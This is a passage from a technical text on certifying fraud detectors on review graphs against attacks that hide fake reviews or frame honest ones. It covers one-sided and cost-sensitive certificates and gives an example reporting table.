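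Liu and colleagues note that verification can be reduced to computing the worst-case margin between the classes. Recording this margin for each node lets a tester determine the certificates for any threshold. Computing the margin takes longer than a yes-or-no check, but it avoids repeating the verification whenever the platform adjusts its alert rate.

### Certificates for one kind of error

Certifying every prediction is unnecessary if only one kind of error matters. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) certify only one sensitive class in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, because they argue that attackers in spam filtering, malware detection and financial fraud detection only try to pass harmful inputs as harmless. Doing the same on YelpChi would reduce the number of reviews to verify by at least 85% in a test on labelled data.

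It also allows a detector designed around that class. Theirs flags an input when its score $g(x)$ is positive, and $g$ is a convex function, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangents. The tangent at the current input therefore gives a safe lower limit on the score everywhere else. If the budget is the total change across all features, the input stays flagged as long as that total is below

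$$r(x) = \frac{g(x)}{\max_i \left|\partial g / \partial x_i\right|}$$

With a score of 3 and slopes of 2 and 0.5, the total change can be anything below 1.5. Computing this limit takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. On a malware dataset it took 0.003 seconds per file, while smoothing with Gaussian noise took 112 seconds.

Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on images and malware, not graphs. The Amazon review graph would be a natural place to test it on fraud, because a model that uses only features already matches the GNNs there and is immune to link attacks. The certificate would cover edits such as a longer username. In its simplest form, the method requires the benign region to be convex, so it suits fraud that lies outside the range of normal behaviour better than fraud within it.

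One-sided certificates make the choice of threshold more important. In the 60-group vote, suppose the threshold for flagging a review drops from 31 fraud votes to 20. The review with 34 fraud votes then stays flagged if up to 14 votes change, instead of three, but the detector also flags every honest review with 20 to 30 fraud votes. Pfrommer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a detector that flags everything has unlimited certificates but no accuracy on the other class.

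Comparing methods at the threshold where both classes have the same accuracy on unattacked data is a poor choice when fraud is rare. With 90% accuracy on each class and a fraud rate of 1%, a detector screening 1,000 accounts would catch nine frauds and raise 99 false alarms. Comparing detectors at a false-alarm rate that the platform can handle is more informative.

The assumption that attackers only try to make fraud look honest is also too strong for review platforms, where a rival can frame honest reviews by surrounding them with obvious fakes. An attacker might also provoke false alarms to overload the moderators. A certificate for fraud predictions covers neither attack, so honest reviews need their own certificates.

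The two errors can still have different costs. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, assign a cost to each change of class that an attacker might cause. For a fraud detector, their measure becomes

$$\text{robust cost} = \frac{C_{\text{hide}}\,U_{\text{fraud}} + C_{\text{frame}}\,U_{\text{honest}}}{N_{\text{fraud}} + N_{\text{honest}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of nodes in each class and $U$ is the number without a certified correct prediction. If only hidden fraud has a cost, the sum covers only fraud nodes, and with a cost of 1 the result is one minus certified fraud recall.

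Per 1,000 YelpChi reviews, the example detector gives certified protection against hiding to about 41 fraudulent reviews, but leaves 226 honest ones wrongly flagged or open to framing. Its robust cost is therefore lower than that of a detector that flags nothing only if a hidden fake costs more than about 5.6 times as much as a framed or wrongly flagged honest review. If only 1% of reviews were fraudulent, with the same detection and certification rates, the ratio would have to exceed 93. A bank might accept such a ratio for large laundering schemes, but a review site might not for a single fake rating.

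Zhang and Evans also put these costs into training to make the model more certifiably robust to the costly errors. On two image datasets, this reduced those errors while roughly preserving ordinary accuracy. Standard cost-sensitive training, which weights errors but ignores attacks, did not make the models robust. Giving fraud extra weight during training may therefore raise recall without producing certificates for the additional fraud it catches.

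### A reporting template by class

The template below combines the example rates with a sample of 400 reviews from each class. The split between successful attacks and unresolved cases is invented. Unresolved cases count as uncertified. If all of them were robust, certified fraud recall would rise from 28% to 33%.

The report should also state the decision threshold, the expected number of alerts per caught fraud, and how the sample was drawn. If the certificates come from a method other than exact verification, a single "no certificate" row replaces the rows for successful attacks and unresolved cases. The last row applies when new reviews do not change the features of existing ones, so a features-only detector's certified results are the same as its ordinary results.

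| | Fraudulent reviews | Honest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Hide the review | Get the review removed |
| Permitted changes | Up to three reviews from new accounts | Up to three reviews from new accounts |
| Reviews in the full graph | 6,677 | 39,277 |
| Reviews tested | 400 | 400 |
| Classified correctly | 280 (70%) | 327 (82%) |
| Correct and certified | 112 (28%) | 294 (74%) |
| 95% interval for the certified share | 24% to 33% | 69% to 78% |
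| Correct, but an attack succeeds | 148 | 25 |
| Correct, but unresolved | 20 | 8 |
| Certified share for an all-benign detector | 0% | 100% |
| Certified share for a features-only detector | Its ordinary fraud recall | Its ordinary share of honest reviews cleared |
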